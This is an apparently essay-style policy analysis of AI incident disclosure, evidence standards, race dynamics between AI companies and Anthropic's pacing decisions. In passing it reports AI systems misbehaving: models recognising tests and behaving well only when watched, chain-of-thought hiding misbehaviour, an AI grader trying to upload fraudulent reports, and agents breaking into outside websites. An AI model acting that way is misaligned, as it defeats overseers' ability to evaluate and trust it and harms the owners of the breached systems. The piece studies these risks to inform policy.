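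A count of published incidents is also a poor way to compare companies, and using it that way gives them a reason not to look for incidents. A company that searches billions of test runs and publishes what it finds will look more dangerous than one that never searches, just as a country that tests many people for a virus finds more cases than one that tests few.

In September, OpenAI announced deadlines for its own disclosures. It promised to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties, which include breaches that other companies or governments most need to hear about, will generally take longer, though OpenAI may issue an early notice.

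The law is stricter in Europe. Under the EU's AI Act, companies with the most advanced models must report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. In the United States, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that include incident reporting. But Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's law did not cover the Hugging Face breach.

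*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the California law, then asked the state to strengthen it after the breach. The company may have learned that the danger was greater than it had thought. It also had a new interest in regulation, because a stricter law could make its competitors publish embarrassing incidents too. As with DuPont's support for limits on CFCs, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from self-interest.

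### Tests that models recognise

Unlike a virus, an AI model may behave differently when it is being studied, so even complete access to a company's test results would not settle how dangerous its models are. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and a safety test passes 95 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 5 percent. But if a dangerous model recognises the test half the time, and always behaves well when it does, it will pass 60 percent of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 14 percent. A government that restricts any model with at least a 10 percent chance of being dangerous could allow the model in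 the first case but would restrict it in the second. If a dangerous model always recognises the test, a pass does not lower the chance of danger.

Developers can also read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes down while working. This let OpenAI see that the agent with the cryptocurrency wallet had questioned whether it had permission to spend the money. But in tests of its newer model, Astra, the company found that this reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before.

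Companies also use AI models to grade other models, and these graders can misbehave too. On 6 October, one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

### Acting before the evidence is firm

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The evidence on AI may never become as firm as the evidence on climate change, so it matters a great deal how much proof governments require before they act.

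Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used similar demands to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues conclude that AI regulation should first aim to help people find and study the risks, and propose 15 goals for doing so. They think Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States could all do much more toward these goals.

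A sceptic could reply that tobacco companies were hiding a danger that scientists had already demonstrated, whereas nobody has demonstrated that AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone who asks for evidence about AI may simply want to know whether it is dangerous. But anyone who wants to know that also has a reason to support rules that produce evidence, because waiting to learn more makes little sense if companies can keep the relevant facts to themselves.

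Such rules also impose a small enough burden to be justified at a low probability of harm. Suppose a danger is 5 percent likely to be real and decisive evidence will arrive in a year. If a reporting rule imposes a burden of 1 unit, and delaying it for a year would add 30 units of harm if the danger is real, the expected harm from waiting is 1.5 units, so the government should adopt the rule now. If halting AI development for the year imposes a burden of 50 units and would avoid 100 units of harm if the danger is real, the expected harm from waiting is 5 units, so the government should wait. The case for waiting depends on decisive evidence arriving, which is much less certain for AI than for a test of a new virus.

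*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that governments should treat simulations, attempts to make systems fail, and historical experience as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. This would let them act before a disaster, but it would also give more influence to whoever designs the simulations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a related danger, "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulators' decisions by supplying large amounts of highly technical information. To prevent this, regulators would need staff who can check the companies' work.

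### Where better reasoning would help

Better collective reasoning could change more decisions about AI than it could have changed about climate change after 1990. By then most governments accepted the basic science, and many still did little. Even people who study the risk from AI disagree widely about how large it is. In the discussion of Krakovna's post, one participant put the chance of AI ending civilisation, or something similar, at about 75 percent, while another cited published estimates of 1 to 10 percent. If society's threshold for an expensive precaution is a 10 percent risk, someone who changed their estimate from 1 percent to 75 percent would reverse their decision about whether to take it.

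If Shah is right that developers can prevent the worst failures, earlier agreement would also help more with AI than in the pandemic. COVID-19 was already spreading by the time the world heard about it, but governments can still influence how companies build and test future AI systems.

Forecasters have less feedback to learn from on AI risk than in past crises, because they cannot practise on catastrophes that have never happened. They can practise on questions such as how soon agents will complete a certain task, and quickly learn whether they were right, but a good record on those questions may not make them reliable at forecasting catastrophes.

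Secrecy also limits what independent researchers can learn about AI risk. In early 2020, anyone could read the daily Covid case counts, though they were incomplete. Independent researchers could trace OpenAI's agents on the German wiki because its edits were public, but they had no similar record of the Medicare breach. In July 2026, even OpenAI had probably not noticed that breach.

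## Whether people who accept the AI risk act sooner

The strongest claim for better reasoning about AI is still Lukas Finnveden's estimate for Forethought that well-calibrated beliefs would more than halve the risk of AI systems seizing control. The estimate assumes that powerful people underestimate a danger they want to avoid, that they could prevent it, and that they would act once they saw it.

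How much accurate beliefs would reduce the risk depends on how many people would act on them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 percent of the risk comes from people who underestimate it, 80 percent of those people would act on an accurate estimate, and their actions would work 80 percent of the time. Accurate beliefs would then remove 51 percent of the risk (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If only 30 percent of those people would act, accurate beliefs would remove 19 percent.

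AI companies offer a more direct test of that assumption than past crises do, because several of their leaders already say the risk is serious.

### Anthropic's promise and its delay

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has worked on the risks of AI since 2016. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic was the first AI company to publish such a policy and that 11 others followed.

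Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed a similar concern, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

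Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy, which was supposed to make Anthropic act on bad news. Declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to look for evidence of danger or declare that it had found any.

The promise was weaker than many people thought. It had an escape clause if competitors did not take equivalent precautions, and Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still saw a loss, because a real pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed governments to act. A company's report admitting that the risk is unacceptable would probably have less effect if the company released the model anyway. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

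In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace for everyone.

Amodei himself called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that a pause made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet.

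On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company also promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on improving AI capabilities.

Anthropic acted within months of receiving new evidence, but slowing down had also become less risky for the company. Employees of its competitors had asked for help with pacing, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal.

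### How much time six weeks buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The delay applies only to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and Anthropic's other research continues.

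The waiting period could matter more. If Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress, the group expects the full automation of AI research to come about two weeks later. Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, which would delay full automation by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from the group's model of a process that nobody has observed, so their agreement is not strong confirmation.

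Anthropic mainly aimed to use the six weeks for safety work, so a delay of 2 to 3 days in capabilities may understate the benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

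Critics consider the sacrifice far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. Karpf objects to letting a company set the pace while it is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Anthropic sold shares eleven days before it announced the delay, raising $81 billion. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have caused the rise, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

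Anthropic's behaviour doesn't clearly show how people act on accurate beliefs, because its critics think its leaders still underestimate the danger. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that an extra year or two could help greatly. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, which would require a deal with China. If Lifland is right, more accurate beliefs could still change what Anthropic does, but its leaders may be hard to persuade. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei has to believe careful work can make AI safe, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. This belief could be motivated, or Amodei may have chosen the strategy because he already held it.

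### Two companies in a race

A simple example shows why two companies might race even if both know the danger. Companies A and B each decide whether to race or slow down. A company that races alone takes a market worth 20, and if both make the same choice, each gets 10. There is no disaster if both slow down. If either races, there is a chance, p, of a disaster that costs each company 100. For simplicity, a second racer does not make the disaster more likely.

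| | Both believe p is 3 percent | Both believe p is 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |
| A races, B slows down | A gets 17, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets −20 |
| Both race | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets −10, B gets −10 |

If A and B both believe the risk is 3 percent, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. They both race and get 7 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had slowed down.

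Now suppose they learn that the risk is really 20 percent. If A expects B to slow down, A also prefers to slow down, because racing would get it 0 instead of 10. Accurate beliefs have made a safe outcome possible. But if A expects B to race, A still prefers to race, because it would lose 10 by racing and 20 by slowing down. The disaster is just as likely whether or not A races, but racing gets A a share of the market.

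What A should do therefore depends on how much it trusts B. If t is the probability that B will slow down, A does better by slowing down only when

p × t > 10 percent.

At a risk of 20 percent, A will hold back only if it is more than 50 percent sure that B will too. At 40 percent, it needs to be only more than 25 percent sure. Below 10 percent, A will race even if it is certain that B won't. If the true risk were 6 percent, both companies would race even if they knew the exact figure, and each would get a payoff of 4 instead of 10. They would need a rule that binds them both. Convincing only one company of the risk doesn't help, because it will expect the other to race.

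Anthropic's new policy follows similar reasoning. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly in the lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk and it has not yet done the same. Amodei wants every leading company to provide such evidence by giving independent evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. Anthropic has begun doing this, and he says a White House accord recommends similar steps for the rest of the industry.

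A company may also race for unselfish reasons. In a reply to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley imagined a company that sees an 80 percent chance of AI going well if it stays in front, but only 60 percent if a competitor leads. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome for humanity less likely, as well as hurting the company. But the leaders of competing companies may each believe that their own company is the safest, and they cannot all be right. Some of them might slow down if they compared their company with the others more accurately.

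### The cryptography announcement

Companies and governments responded faster in December 2026 to a problem with cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secret. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the methods now in use. They told the US government before they told the public. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

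Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged other organisations to make the same change, according to Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they would move their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Specialists could check the finding, and British officials confirmed that it existed, though they saw no immediate threat. The newer methods do not have the weaknesses, and no powerful industry seems to depend on the old ones.

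However, the substitute was already available when the two companies were planning to take several years. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that some government systems already faced a deadline of 1 January. So the new finding is the best explanation for the earlier dates, though the ready substitute and lack of opposition help explain why it was enough to bring them forward.

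The companies also had much stronger incentives to act than companies racing to build AI. A company that replaces its cryptography protects its own secrets even if its competitors do nothing, whereas one that slows its AI development alone may lose its market and leave the danger almost unchanged. Waiting was also risky, because adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

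Disclosure was also easier because finding a weakness in cryptography earns a company credit rather than the blame it would get for admitting that its agent broke into a government website, as OpenAI had to do in Australia. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they have not published the discovery dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long reporting took. The new timetable is also only a promise so far.

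### Which improvements would shorten which delays

Researchers at Forethought hope that AI itself will improve collective reasoning. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that as AI takes over more research and development, anyone with enough computing power could quickly build strong tools for forecasting or checking claims. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* sketches several such tools, including one that shows how reliable a speaker has been on a topic and another that traces a claim to its source.

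Such tools would help with some delays much more than others.

| Improvement | Delay it could shorten | Example for AI | What could still cause delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nobody has noticed the danger | Searching test runs for misbehaviour | Whoever finds it may keep quiet |
| Calibration | People underestimate a known danger | Forecasters with public track records | Companies may still race |
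| Settling disputes | Groups disagree about the facts | Tracing claims to their sources | People may object to the policy for other reasons |
| Disclosure | People who could act have not been told | Evaluators inside companies, duties to report | Governments may lack the power or staff to act |
| Knowledge of others' views | People wait because they expect others to race or object | Opinion polls, pledges that outsiders can verify | The others may really intend to race |

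For companies that already take the risk seriously, disclosure and knowing others' views seem most useful. In the two-company example, calibration corrects p, while evidence about a competitor's actions raises t if that competitor has slowed down. Calibration should matter more for people who still think the risk is negligible.

AI forecasting tools would have the same trouble as human forecasters in getting practice on catastrophes. Forethought acknowledges a similar problem with very long-range forecasts, and warns that a tool could mislead people without anyone noticing. Poor tools could also win trust early and be hard to replace. AI companies have the computing power to build these tools, but they also have a stake in the tools' forecasts about AI risk. Forethought suggests that organisations with better incentives could evaluate the tools publicly, which would cost less than building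 their own.

People who would rather not know about a danger may not use the tools at all. Forethought's partial solution is to get people to adopt a forecasting method before they learn that it will contradict them. Anthropic tried something similar by choosing its danger thresholds in advance, but this gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached them. An independent evaluator would have less reason to avoid saying so.

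Voters may support AI regulation more than legislators expect, much as people underestimate one another's support for climate action. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 51 percent of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15 percent of AI experts. More than half of each group worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating it. People can be concerned about AI because of their jobs or false information, so these answers do not show how many expect a catastrophe or would accept a slowdown.
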